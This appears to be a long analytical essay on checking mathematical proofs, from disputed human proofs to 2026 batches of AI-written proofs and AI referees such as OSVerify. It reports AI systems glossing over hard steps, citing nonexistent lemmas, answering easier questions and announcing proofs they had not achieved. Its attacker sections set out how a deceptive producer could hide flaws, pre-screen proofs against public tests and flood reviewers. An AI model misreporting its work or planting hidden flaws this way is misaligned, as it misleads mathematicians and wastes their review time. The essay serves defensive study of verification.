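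Regan's suspicion was largely right. Deolalikar planned to describe fast computation in a logical language and show that this language could not express k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions with k terms each. The full language captures all of P, but the argument relied on two restrictions that Deolalikar believed were harmless. Neil Immerman, one of the founders of this branch of logic, explained in a letter that the restricted language captures only part of P. The argument could therefore at best show that k-SAT lies outside that part. Lipton (2010), in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?*, published the letter on August 12. Urquhart (2010), in *P NP buzz*, pointed out the next day that Albert Atserias, Anuj Dawar and Steven Lindell had already raised very similar objections.

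Other readers could tell that the proof failed without finding the faulty step. Deolalikar argued that k-SAT is hard because its solutions form a complicated pattern. Lipton and Regan (2010), in *The P≠NP "Proof" Is One Week Old*, explain why that cannot be enough. A related problem, XOR-SAT, seems to produce the same patterns, yet a computer can solve it quickly because it is a system of linear equations. Ryan Williams found an even simpler objection. Given one solution to a formula, we can reverse the meaning of every variable that is true in it. The distances between the formula's solutions stay the same, but setting every variable to false is now a solution, so a program can find it on its first try. For example, "x or y" has the solutions 10, 01 and 11, writing 1 for true. Starting from the solution 10, we reverse x to get "not x, or y", which has the solutions 00, 11 and 01. An argument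 that depends only on the pattern would have to show that this trivial version is hard too.

On August 14 Tao traced the problem to a missing definition. A crucial passage on pages 99 and 100 did not make clear whether "the variables" were the original variables of k-SAT or a larger set that included auxiliary ones. Problems in P have solutions with a simple description if auxiliary variables are allowed. At best, Deolalikar had shown that the solutions of k-SAT have no simple description without them, and the two facts are compatible. Tao wrote in the comments on Lipton and Regan's post that Deolalikar would probably have found the problem himself if he had written down a precise definition.

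Deolalikar did not accept that the proof had failed. He updated the paper several times during the first week, posted a three-page synopsis and promised to deal with the objections in a version for journal review. Lipton and Regan were disappointed that he had not engaged with Immerman's main point. By August 17, the only further news that the blog post *My last post on the alleged P NE NP paper* (2010) predicted was a retraction, which never came. A month later, a commenter on Lipton's *An Update on Vinay Deolalikar's Proof* (2010) passed on word from Immerman that Deolalikar had sent out a revised paper. No version appears to have been accepted since, and the matter ended because experts stopped reading.

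According to Science News, about a dozen leading researchers dropped their other work for a week, and readers posted more than 1,000 comments. In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, Aaronson was grateful to them but warned that such an effort would not scale if claims of this quality arrived several times a year. A dozen researcher-weeks for each of the 372 major problems in OpenAI's release of October 2026 would take one specialist about 86 years.

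A later attempt took much less effort to settle. In August 2017 Norbert Blum, a computer scientist in Bonn, posted a 38-page proof that P ≠ NP. Readers noticed that its method would also have shown that a certain function is hard to compute, although Éva Tardos had shown decades earlier that it is easy. This made the error plain, and Blum withdrew the paper in less than three weeks, with a note that the proof was wrong.

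### Hales and the Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the one greengrocers use for oranges, which fills about 74% of it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, part of which was by his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer code and data. The text reduced the problem to a finite but very large number of cases, which a computer then checked.

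The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees for Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, who ran a seminar on it. They tested many individual claims, some of which took weeks, and found every one correct. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99% certain of the proof but could not certify it, in particular the computer calculations. The journal's editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify it. The *Annals* published an abridged version in 2005.

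The panel's 99% figure was a judgment based on spot checks, which can easily miss a single wrong case among thousands. The panel's confidence therefore depended partly on believing that Hales was careful and honest. The same checks would have justified much less confidence in a proof by a hostile author.

Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started the Flyspeck project to write a formal proof. His team finished in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Checking one group of inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team found mistakes in the original text and published a list of corrections, but the theorem held. Hales also reorganized the argument to make it easier to formalize, so the formal proof verifies the theorem but not every page of the 1998 manuscript.

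Hales's formal proof is the clearest case of formalization settling what referees could not. It took eleven years because people had to write most of it by hand, which AI has since made much less necessary. It also depended on Hales himself, who had more reason than anyone else to do the work and responded to the referees' doubts by doing more of it.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers on his website, about 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture using what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory. The conjecture is about positive whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor, where a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, called r, is usually larger than c. An exception is 5 + 27 = 32, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30. The conjecture is that c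 rarely exceeds r by much. More precisely, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many triples have c greater than r raised to that exponent.

Mochizuki had proved an important conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck's in the 1990s, so number theorists took the claim seriously. Many gave up on the papers, which introduce many new terms and rely on hundreds of pages of his earlier work. Vesselin Dimitrov and Akshay Venkatesh found an error in the fourth paper within weeks, and Mochizuki acknowledged and corrected it. Workshops in Oxford in 2015 and Kyoto in 2016 did not help most outsiders decide whether the proof was correct.

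In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, specialists in nearby fields, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then wrote a ten-page report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, which located a gap in the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. That proof compares quantities measured in several copies of the real numbers. Scholze and Stix argued that once you match the copies consistently, the comparison introduces an error so large that the resulting inequality is useless.

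Mochizuki replied at much greater length that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood the theory. In his view, they had simplified it by treating some objects as identical when the theory has to keep them separate, and the contradiction they found was in their simplified version. Scholze and Stix saw no reason why the simplification should matter and did not think Mochizuki had given one.

Nobody has explained the disputed step in Mochizuki's proof in a way that convinces number theorists outside his circle, and most of them still regard the conjecture as open. His defenders do have some good points. A few mathematicians who spent years studying the theory say the proof is correct, whereas Scholze and Stix's discussions in Kyoto lasted less than a week. Referees also accepted the papers after more than seven years. But the journal that published them in 2021 belongs to Mochizuki's institute, and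 he was its chief editor, although he took no part in the decision. Most of the theory's advocates had also learned it from him or his close associates. Kirti Joshi, at the University of Arizona, has offered a different way to repair the argument, but both Mochizuki and Scholze reject it.

In 2023 the Japanese businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a published paper showing a fundamental flaw in Mochizuki's theory, a prize similar to the Wolfskehl Prize but for a refutation. In 2025 Mochizuki supported translating the theory into Lean to free the question from academic politics. At that point the translation was only planned, so there was no formal proof to check.

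A successful formalization would settle whether the conjecture is true. The abc conjecture can be stated in a few lines of Lean, which any number theorist could read with a little help, and the kernel's check would not depend on either side's reputation. A failed attempt would settle much less, because Mochizuki could say that the translators had misunderstood the theory, just as he says of Scholze and Stix. A neutral team might still make progress by formalizing only Corollary 3.12 and the definitions it uses. The two sides would then have to agree only on whether the definitions were faithful.

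### Kapranov and Voevodsky's false theorem

Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky announced their theorem in a two-page Russian note in 1990 and published an 18-page version the next year. The theorem was about ∞-groupoids, which are algebraic structures made up of points, paths between points, deformations of one path into another, and so on through all higher dimensions. They stated that a relatively simple kind, in which the rule for combining paths holds exactly, can describe every shape up to continuous deformation.

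In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper showing that the simple kind cannot describe even an ordinary sphere. A sphere has a relation between its two-dimensional and three-dimensional features that the exact rules remove. If Simpson was right, the theorem was false, but he did not identify the mistake in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof, so readers couldn't tell which paper contained an error. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

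In the meantime Voevodsky had won a Fields Medal. He later explained that both authors had strong reputations by the time Simpson's paper appeared. Other mathematicians doubted the theorem enough to avoid using it, but nobody challenged its authors directly. Voevodsky's publication list, *Publications*, now includes a warning that Simpson showed the main theorem to be false.

The damage was small because people avoided the result, but they relied on rumour and private judgment to do so. Anyone outside the field who looked up the theorem, or an AI system that learned mathematics from the literature, would have found a published proof by respected authors. The paper's length does not explain the failure to check it, since a patient specialist could have worked through its 18 pages in a few weeks. Voevodsky concluded that mathematicians rarely check a technical argument in detail if they trust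 the author and the argument resembles others they know to be correct. This and other errors led him to spend much of his later career on proof assistants.

### What decided who read a claim

Reputation and endorsements did the most to get a claim read. Deolalikar's job and Cook's email brought in experts who would have deleted the same 102 pages from a stranger. Cook had only called the attempt relatively serious, which is easy to hear as "probably right". A second post, *P NP buzz*, noted that his cautious wording was arguably accurate but could still mislead people. Aaronson advises readers to ignore credentials altogether, partly because mathematicians have made terrible mistakes by relying on them. Rute twice saw people with no mathematical standing solve problems close to his own field. Specialists worked through their unreadable proofs, which was easier because the problems were obscure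 and had attracted few false claims.

AI-written text can't create a reputation by itself, but it can benefit from the reputation of whoever presents it. An established mathematician may submit an AI-written proof without having understood it, and mathematicians will consider the next claim from an AI company that has solved famous problems.

Aaronson offers eight warning signs that readers can use in place of credentials when skimming a claimed proof of P ≠ NP. Three concern presentation: the paper lacks lemmas and theorems, it lacks a clear overview, or its author is already reflecting on what the achievement means. Deolalikar's paper had trouble with all three, but a language model can easily avoid them.

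Four more signs concern the mathematics. The author can't explain why the argument doesn't also apply to easy problems such as XOR-SAT, or the proof ignores known fast algorithms, produces no weaker results along the way, or fails to include known results as special cases. An AI system can write confidently about each of these, but a specialist can test what it writes against problems whose answers are known. The last sign is heavy use of descriptive complexity, the field in which Immerman found the flaw. Aaronson admits that this sign amounts to profiling, and Atserias, who works in the field, objected that it was unfair.

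The mathematical tests are the hardest signals to fake, and they take readers little time. They were enough to reject Blum's paper and would have been enough to reject Deolalikar's. But they require closely related problems with known answers, which many conjectures lack. They are also public, so someone producing proofs in bulk could run them first and send out only the papers that passed. Any flaws left in those papers would be ones the tests can't detect.

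Critics did best when they could point to the exact place where a proof failed. Immerman and Fleck could do this. Simpson's counterexample was logically sufficient, but the authors did not act on it for 15 years because it didn't show where their proof failed. Scholze and Stix did name a corollary, but the author disputed their reading of it. A proof with its key step marked is therefore attractive to a busy expert, who can go straight to that step. AI-written text can mark a key step too. A deceptive proof could direct readers to a difficult but correct lemma when the error is in a routine estimate thirty pages earlier. A human author could do the same, but would need to know where the error was and have the patience to write convincingly around it.

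Experts also watch how an author responds to criticism. Blum conceded, Hales did more work, and Deolalikar made promises, while some of the Fermat authors sent a second or third attempt with new mistakes. In the Rute discussion, Timothy Chow suggested Gordeev and Haeusler's claimed proof that NP = PSPACE as a test case for formal checking. Chow does not expect the proof to be correct, but he has corresponded with Haeusler, who seems serious about formalizing it. Haeusler might accept that the proof is incomplete if Lean keeps rejecting it. Such willingness matters a lot when each reply takes the author days of work.

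A polite, detailed reply to objections counts for less when the author is an AI system, or someone using one, because it takes almost no effort to produce. The system can also concede every objection and post a repaired paper within the hour. After less than a week of revisions by one person, Immerman already had to specify which version of Deolalikar's paper his page numbers referred to. Before reading a new version from a faster author, a reader could reasonably insist on an explanation of what was wrong with the old one and which later steps had depended on the error.

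## Hidden errors in AI-written proofs released in bulk

In 2026 mathematicians received several large batches of AI-written proofs and checked some of them closely enough to count the errors. The people who released the batches wanted the proofs to be correct and usually said how much checking they had done, so these were not attacks. But the batches are the best evidence so far of how often such proofs fail, what the errors look like and how much expert time it takes to find them.

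### First Proof

In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research. Most were lemmas from longer papers, and the team had proved all ten, each in about five pages or less. They posted encrypted proofs, invited anyone to try the questions with AI, and released the proofs on February 13. Until then, an AI system could find nothing online to copy except a short sketch of one answer.

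The organizers also tested Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro on the questions. The models' best answers to two of the ten were correct. One of these was better than the organizers' own solution, although its main idea was in an existing paper. For a third question, the models gave the right theorem with a garbled proof. On the other seven, they left serious gaps, solved an easier problem or, in one case, reported failure. OpenAI entered ten attempts by an internal model. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, experts believed that at least five were likely to be correct, while another had looked correct at first but no longer did.

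An expert had to read each answer, because a question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples and the answers couldn't be marked against a key. In the first round this happened informally in an online discussion, and nobody verified how much help the AI systems had received from people. For the second round, in June, the organizers ran every system themselves. They recruited about 30 referees over several rounds of invitations and gave each some research funding.

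Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that the referees met at Harvard for two days and knew the AI systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees read each of the 39 solutions, which could be up to 12 pages long. They rated a solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection, and the first two ratings counted as passes. An error was minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and that the fix wouldn't need review.

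| Round | Who ran the AI systems | Who checked the proofs | Questions solved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | the organizers, and separately the public | the author of each question | 2, by the best answers in the organizers' tests |
| June 2026 | the organizers | about 30 anonymous referees | 7, by at least one of four systems |
| October 2026 | the organizers | two or three referees for each submission | 9, by the best of five systems |

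In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten solutions for $117, or about $12 each. The most expensive system, which made many calls to the same model, cost $4,799. Thirty referees worked for two days, which is 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half per solution. At that rate, one person would need more than four years to check the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, though some of them are far longer than 12 pages. Giving each manuscript a response on the scale of the one to Deolalikar would take that person 86 years.

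Referees didn't always agree about the same short proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the June reports to build a test for AI checkers. It leaves out one system whose proofs were full of errors, and keeps only the proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of about 30 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. Some of the disagreements were probably about how serious an error was rather than whether it existed. The 13 flawed proofs contained 24 distinct errors, fewer than two each on average, so a referee who skipped one difficult paragraph could have missed every error in a proof.

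The best systems had improved by October. In June, a system from a team mostly at ETH Zurich solved six problems, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in October the team's system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. A system that relied on an open-weight model solved none in October.

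The October scores ran from −1 to 1, with zero for not answering, so that a wrong proof could score lower than no answer. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. Its users at least knew which problems it had declined. Someone who receives ten confident answers from a system that usually gets nine right still has to check all ten.

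### What the errors looked like

In the June reports, referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems wrote out the routine parts of an argument in great detail and hurried through the hardest ones. A solution might justify a crucial claim by "standard arguments" that it never gave. ChatGPT had done something similar in February with a question about polynomials. It collected standard facts for three pages, made a false claim at the key point, and then said that a well-known technique would finish the proof. Nikhil Srivastava, who had set the question, could not make sense of these last steps. Spot checks are likely to miss errors placed like this.

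Citations hid other false steps. One June solution relied on two lemmas attributed to published papers. Neither lemma seems to be in those papers, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one lemma. In February, ChatGPT cited the short sketch on Martin Hairer's homepage as if it were a detailed proof, and in another case a model invented a paper. The June referees flagged missing or faulty references in 23 of the 39 solutions. Twelve of these had at least one citation that was wrong, did not support the claim or did not exist. Checking a cited step requires finding and reading another paper, and readers who trust the citation skip that check.

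Some answers were valid arguments for something other than what was asked. Lauren Williams had asked for a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, whose long-run behaviour matches a given formula. She ruled out chains that used the formula in their own rules. The models usually offered the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard recipe that produces a matching chain for any formula by using the formula in the chain's rules. Sometimes they replaced the formula with an equivalent one, which made its use harder to spot.

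Paul Nelson asked for a single function that would work in every case, but some answers chose a different function for each case. That problem is much easier and has a well-known solution. Only some of these answers included a statement that the problem solved was weaker. A referee who checked only whether each line followed from the one before could have approved them all.

An error can also be hard to find but simple once pointed out. Mohammed Abouzaid had asked whether one can always smooth a certain kind of flat-faced surface. The AI systems correctly showed how to smooth it near each corner and then tried to join the smoothed parts. One of them assumed that the regions around the edges could be kept apart from those around the corners, but they must overlap because every edge runs into a corner. Abouzaid knew there must be a gap because the argument never explained how the separate choices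 fitted together, yet he found it only after a careful reading. Fixing it would have taken a lot of calculation.

Shmuel Weinberger found a quicker way to reject AI proofs of a claim about the symmetries of certain spaces. The proofs all relied on only a few general properties, and the mathematician Fowler had already built examples that had those properties but contradicted the claim. Any proof that relied only on those properties therefore had to fail, including ones Weinberger had not seen. Readers had rejected Blum's proof of P ≠ NP in a similar way. Weinberger also found a false lemma in the AI proofs. It implied that sliding the entire number line sideways must leave some point where it was.

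None of these errors showed in the layout. In June, OpenAI supplied a prompt instructing ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to produce a typeset document with careful lemmas and theorem statements, and not to stop until it had a complete proof. A human author who writes numbered lemmas has usually thought about each one, but the model included them because the prompt required them, and a model could do that just as well without a proof.

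Even when a proof was correct, its exposition could be unreliable. A referee called one June solution's summary of its own strategy "at best misleading", although all the technical details were right. Three systems solved a problem by Richard Schwartz by closely following his earlier paper on Möbius bands, and two of them kept his labels T, B, D and H without citing the paper. Those solutions were correct, but a flawed proof could just as easily copy the vocabulary and structure of a trusted paper. Readers could then trust it because the argument looked familiar, which is the danger Voevodsky warned about.

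### The 700 Erdős problems

The First Proof referees had a human solution for every question, but readers of a proof of an open problem have nothing to compare it with and may not even know whether the problem is still open. Google DeepMind tried this harder case with Aletheia, a research agent that writes, checks and revises prose proofs. The researchers ran it on 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős problems listed as open, had it screen its own attempts, and gave those that passed to human experts.

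*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the study's final count classified 13 of the 700 problems as addressed. Eight of the solutions were already in the literature, and the other five seemed new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with only four. *From Solvers to Research* cautions that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because it combines new proofs with rediscovered ones and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

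A problem labelled "open" may already have been solved. Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that the label roughly means that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, including number 397, which turned out to have been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

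The database can also misstate a problem. Sawhney and Sellke corrected a misprint in the statement of problem 1041, and an AI system that took the misprinted version literally could have proved something Erdős never asked. So after confirming that a proof is valid, an expert still has to check whether it is new and whether it answers the intended question. A deceiver could exploit this by submitting valid proofs of misprinted or long-settled questions and leaving experts to find out that they are worthless.

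### OpenAI's ten results in August

On August 1, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 a result. This estimate excludes the manuscripts, which people prepared with the model's help, and the formal proofs, which the model wrote afterwards. OpenAI described the ten as a selection, so the figure probably also excludes problems the model failed to solve.

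The results that Kallel measured range from sphere packing to the closest vector problem, so no single specialist could referee them all. The manuscripts run to 249 pages. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that OpenAI also listed twelve formal statements, with the file and axioms for each, so that a reader who trusts the checker can read the statements instead of the manuscripts. The same list gave the review status as "agent-reviewed". AI agents had looked at the formal proofs, but peer review had not begun. OpenAI did say it took responsibility for the correctness of the results.

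*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) followed later that month. It examined the manuscript of August 1 and the public files as they stood on August 2, so later repairs could not change what it covered. It found local errors in the prose but no surviving error in a principal result, and the formal proofs of the main results contained no `sorry` placeholders. The audit did not try to reconstruct every line, and it warned that a set of favourable reports can make a question look more settled than it is.

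The formal proofs support only the theorems, so errors in the manuscripts' prose are unsurprising. The audit's result is encouraging for the August release, but OpenAI had chosen these ten, people had worked on the manuscripts, and every result had a formal proof. Any of these conditions may be missing in a larger batch.

### The 722 manuscripts of October

OpenAI announced a much larger release on October 6 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had given about 4,000 problems to the model that produced its Navier–Stokes proof the month before, and it published 722 manuscripts on 372 of the problems. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, and a result took about three hours of computing on average.

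In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. They report that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

These results had received far less checking than the August ones. Only 42% came with a complete formal proof, and by October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warned that some results without a formal version could have issues, which it promised to fix quickly. A mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem doubted that anyone had properly checked all the results.

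By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider that many repairs normal for research at this level. But four days is little time to read 722 papers, so these counts are a minimum. If the 42% applies to problems, about 216 had no complete formal proof. The best system in First Proof's October round had a failure rate of one in ten. If the same share of these 216 were wrong, about 22 results would be false or unproved.

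The real number could be much lower, because OpenAI published results on fewer than one in ten of the problems it tried and may have discarded the doubtful proofs. It could also be higher, because many of these problems are much harder than First Proof's. Nobody appears to have published an error count for the whole release since, although an AI referee called OSVerify has reviewed eleven of OpenAI's preprints.

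Outsiders can't estimate the error rate from how OpenAI produced the results either. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for ten results. For the rest, readers can't tell whether the model kept to one argument from the start or submitted one after several others had failed.

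Papers in the release also depend on one another. One claims to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page paper relies on two other new results from the release, both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers independently had a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the theorem would have a 14% chance of being unproved. A referee who found no mistake in the 62 pages would have checked only one of the three papers.

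The longest paper is not necessarily the riskiest. A 199-page manuscript in the same release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. At least four other papers in the release cite it, so an error would have spread. But this result has a formal proof, which an outsider has rechecked, and the formal statement is nine lines long. Those lines use Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a misformalization. Checking them is much easier than finding an expert willing to referee the 62-page paper and the two it relies on.

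OpenAI changed its approach three weeks later. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on October 26, announced three further results and described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organize groups to understand the new results and advise on how to release them. Calling an unread manuscript data is more honest than calling it a theorem, but someone still has to read it. The more useful change was finding willing readers for three results instead of leaving hundreds for whoever was interested.

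### How an attacker's batch would differ

OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, more than 3,600 of which have no published result. A company that cares about its reputation has good reason to withhold failed proofs. But an attacker could discard the obvious failures and release the failed proofs that look complete. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $12 a problem in June, and at that price, attempting 3,600 problems would cost about $43,000.

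An attacker wouldn't need to design the errors, either. In First Proof, models asked for correct proofs glossed over the hardest step, cited nonexistent lemmas and answered easier questions than the ones they were given. Many of those errors were crude enough for a specialist to find in a day or two. But better models make fewer crude errors, and an attacker could use an AI referee to discard the proofs whose errors were easiest to find.

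Honest producers also help correct their own mistakes. OpenAI withdrew or repaired 17 proofs within four days and keeps every earlier version public, so readers can see what changed. Someone who wanted the flaws to survive could dispute each objection or post a new version that moved the gap somewhere else. Each of those 17 proofs could then have led to an argument like the one over Deolalikar's paper. First Proof's referees had other advantages that the targets of a flood would lack. They volunteered, received funding, read at most 12 pages at a time, and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics.

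The October release would have been a good place to hide a flawed proof. More than half of the honest results had no complete formal proof either, so readers could infer very little about a paper's soundness from the lack of one. As formalization gets easier, a missing formal proof should become stronger evidence of a flaw. If OpenAI had held back every result until its model could formalize it, readers would have had far fewer papers to worry about, and a stranger's unformalized proof of a famous conjecture would have looked much more suspicious.

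## How well AI referees find hidden errors

When a proof is submitted in prose without a formal version, a person or another AI system has to check it for errors. An AI referee can be useful without replacing experts, but it has to reject most flawed proofs and accept nearly all valid ones so that people have fewer papers to read.

### Asking for a verdict

The simplest method is to give a language model the proof and ask whether it is correct. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a trial of this with GPT-5 on 48 attempts at two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 rejected only 41 and wrongly accepted the other 7. Neither showing GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison nor taking a majority vote over five verdicts solved this.

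Models also tend to accept the claim they are asked to check, which is a problem because an open conjecture may be false. In one test in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, the statement to prove was false. Human graders noticed and gave the submitted "proofs" zero, while AI judges awarded them marks. In another test, one direction of an "if and only if" statement was false, and AI judges marked down the solvers that pointed this out.

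A proof's layout can mislead models as well as people. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that strong models accepted false proofs whose structure looked rigorous. The paper's method makes the model reconstruct each step, listing what the proof has established so far and which outside results the step needs. With this method, the model accepted no flawed proofs, though the set of problems was small.

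Asking the same model to check a proof more times helps only up to a point. Nie and colleagues had a model vote repeatedly on research proofs and set the number of votes needed for rejection so that it rejected at most 5% of valid ones. It caught 36% of the flawed proofs with 16 votes per proof and the same share with 64. Extra votes give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a particular proof, but they don't help if the model usually overlooks the error.

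### How OSVerify works

Nie and colleagues built their AI referee, OSVerify, on the idea that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one. They tested this on solutions to the First Proof problems. When a model judged whole solutions, it gave a flawed one a higher rejection score than a valid one about 68% of the time. When it judged individual objections, it scored a serious error above a harmless or imaginary one about 90% of the time. The 90% figure is less certain than the 68% figure because a stronger AI model labeled the objections.

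OSVerify starts by splitting the proof in two at a natural boundary, then splits each half again unless it is too simple to divide. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole proof, two halves and four quarters.

For each piece, a model then lists possible errors, with the rest of the proof still in view. For each one, it has to quote the relevant text, explain why the step fails and describe how the failure affects the conclusion. Its instructions are to ignore typos and routine algebra, and to report a missing justification only if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods.

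Next, a validator, which can be the same model with different instructions, receives the problem, the full proof and one of the proposed errors. It classifies the error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats the judgment 16 times. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any error receives, and OSVerify rejects the proof if that score reaches a threshold.

OSVerify rejects a paper if its validator confirms even one error, so the validator must rarely confirm mistaken objections. Suppose a long but valid paper draws 20 mistaken objections, and the validator has an independent 1% chance of confirming each. OSVerify will then reject the paper 18% of the time. Nie and colleagues therefore also trained a version of the validator on 1,687 proposed errors, about half of them substantial, all from competition problems.

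### Competition proofs and research proofs

Nie and colleagues used two fairly weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate a referee facing problems it could not reliably solve. The table gives the share of flawed proofs that gpt-oss-120b rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates, and Hard2Verify consists of AI-written solutions to competition-level problems.

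| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| 16 votes | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

The model scored zero on those two sets because a single verdict wrongly rejected more than 5% of the valid proofs, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every proof. The model may still have found errors. GPT-5 mini did about as well as gpt-oss-120b on research proofs, where OSVerify raised GPT-5 mini's share from 43% to 60%.

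The samples are small. The First Proof set has 59 flawed and 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit on wrong rejections allows only one. Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same valid proofs they used to report the results. A journal could not do this with new submissions. As a check, they set thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then caught 45 of the 58 flawed Putnam proofs and wrongly rejected 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting caught none of the flawed proofs. They report no such check for research proofs.

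The trained version lets through 10% of flawed Putnam proofs but 38% of flawed research proofs. If 2% of submissions are valid, the review-cost formula gives about 6 expert reviews per valid result at the Putnam rate and about 20 at the research rate. Research proofs are longer and rely on literature the referee may not know. The step-by-step study also found that models had trouble with conventions that specialists in a field never write down.

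Part of the improvement on the Putnam proofs may have come from the validator learning to recognize style, since all the valid proofs were official solutions and all the flawed ones were AI-written. On Hard2Verify, where AI systems wrote both kinds, training did not help. Nie and colleagues instead say this is because the untrained validator was already confirming nearly all the serious errors that the first stage had found. Either way, 62% is a better guide than 90% to how these models would perform on a flood of research papers.

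Human labels can also be wrong. Specialists had marked every step of one Hard2Verify solution as correct, although it relied on the false claim that if a rectangle is cut into smaller ones and no three of them share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. A square cut into a top half and two smaller squares below it is a counterexample. No three pieces share a corner, but the cut between the lower squares stops halfway up. Nie and colleagues reclassified this solution and four others from valid to invalid.

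### Eleven preprints and the Manin constant

For research papers, OSVerify's developers switched to much stronger models. They ran the system on eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem, such as the four-dimensional Kakeya problem. In every preprint, it found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's own models had missed, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions of all eleven survived revision.

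A journal that rejected any paper with a confirmed error would have rejected eleven papers whose main theorems held up. The review also can't show how often OSVerify misses a fatal flaw, because none of these papers is known to have had one.

An AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by Kamnitzer is better evidence on that point. The conjecture is that two ways of building a basis in representation theory give the same result. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Pro wrote the first draft and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

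The best-documented case concerns elliptic curves, which are curves given by certain cubic equations. Each elliptic curve with rational coefficients is the image of a standard curve under a map, and the Manin constant is a scale factor of that map. In 1971, Yuri Manin conjectured that this factor is always 1 or −1 for one distinguished curve in each family. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) prove this in *On The Manin Constant* and describe in an appendix how they used AI. Early on, their AI agents announced a proof of the conjecture, but the mathematicians found that the agents had proved only a weaker statement.

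After the draft was complete, Chi ran twelve independent checks on it with Codex on GPT-6 Astra and with Claude Opus 5.5. None reported a mistake. Liu then ran OSVerify on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, and it found a false claim that a certain power series always has rational coefficients. The claim affected three places in the paper, and OSVerify suggested a fix for them. Another run of OSVerify, on GPT-6 Astra, found nothing else.

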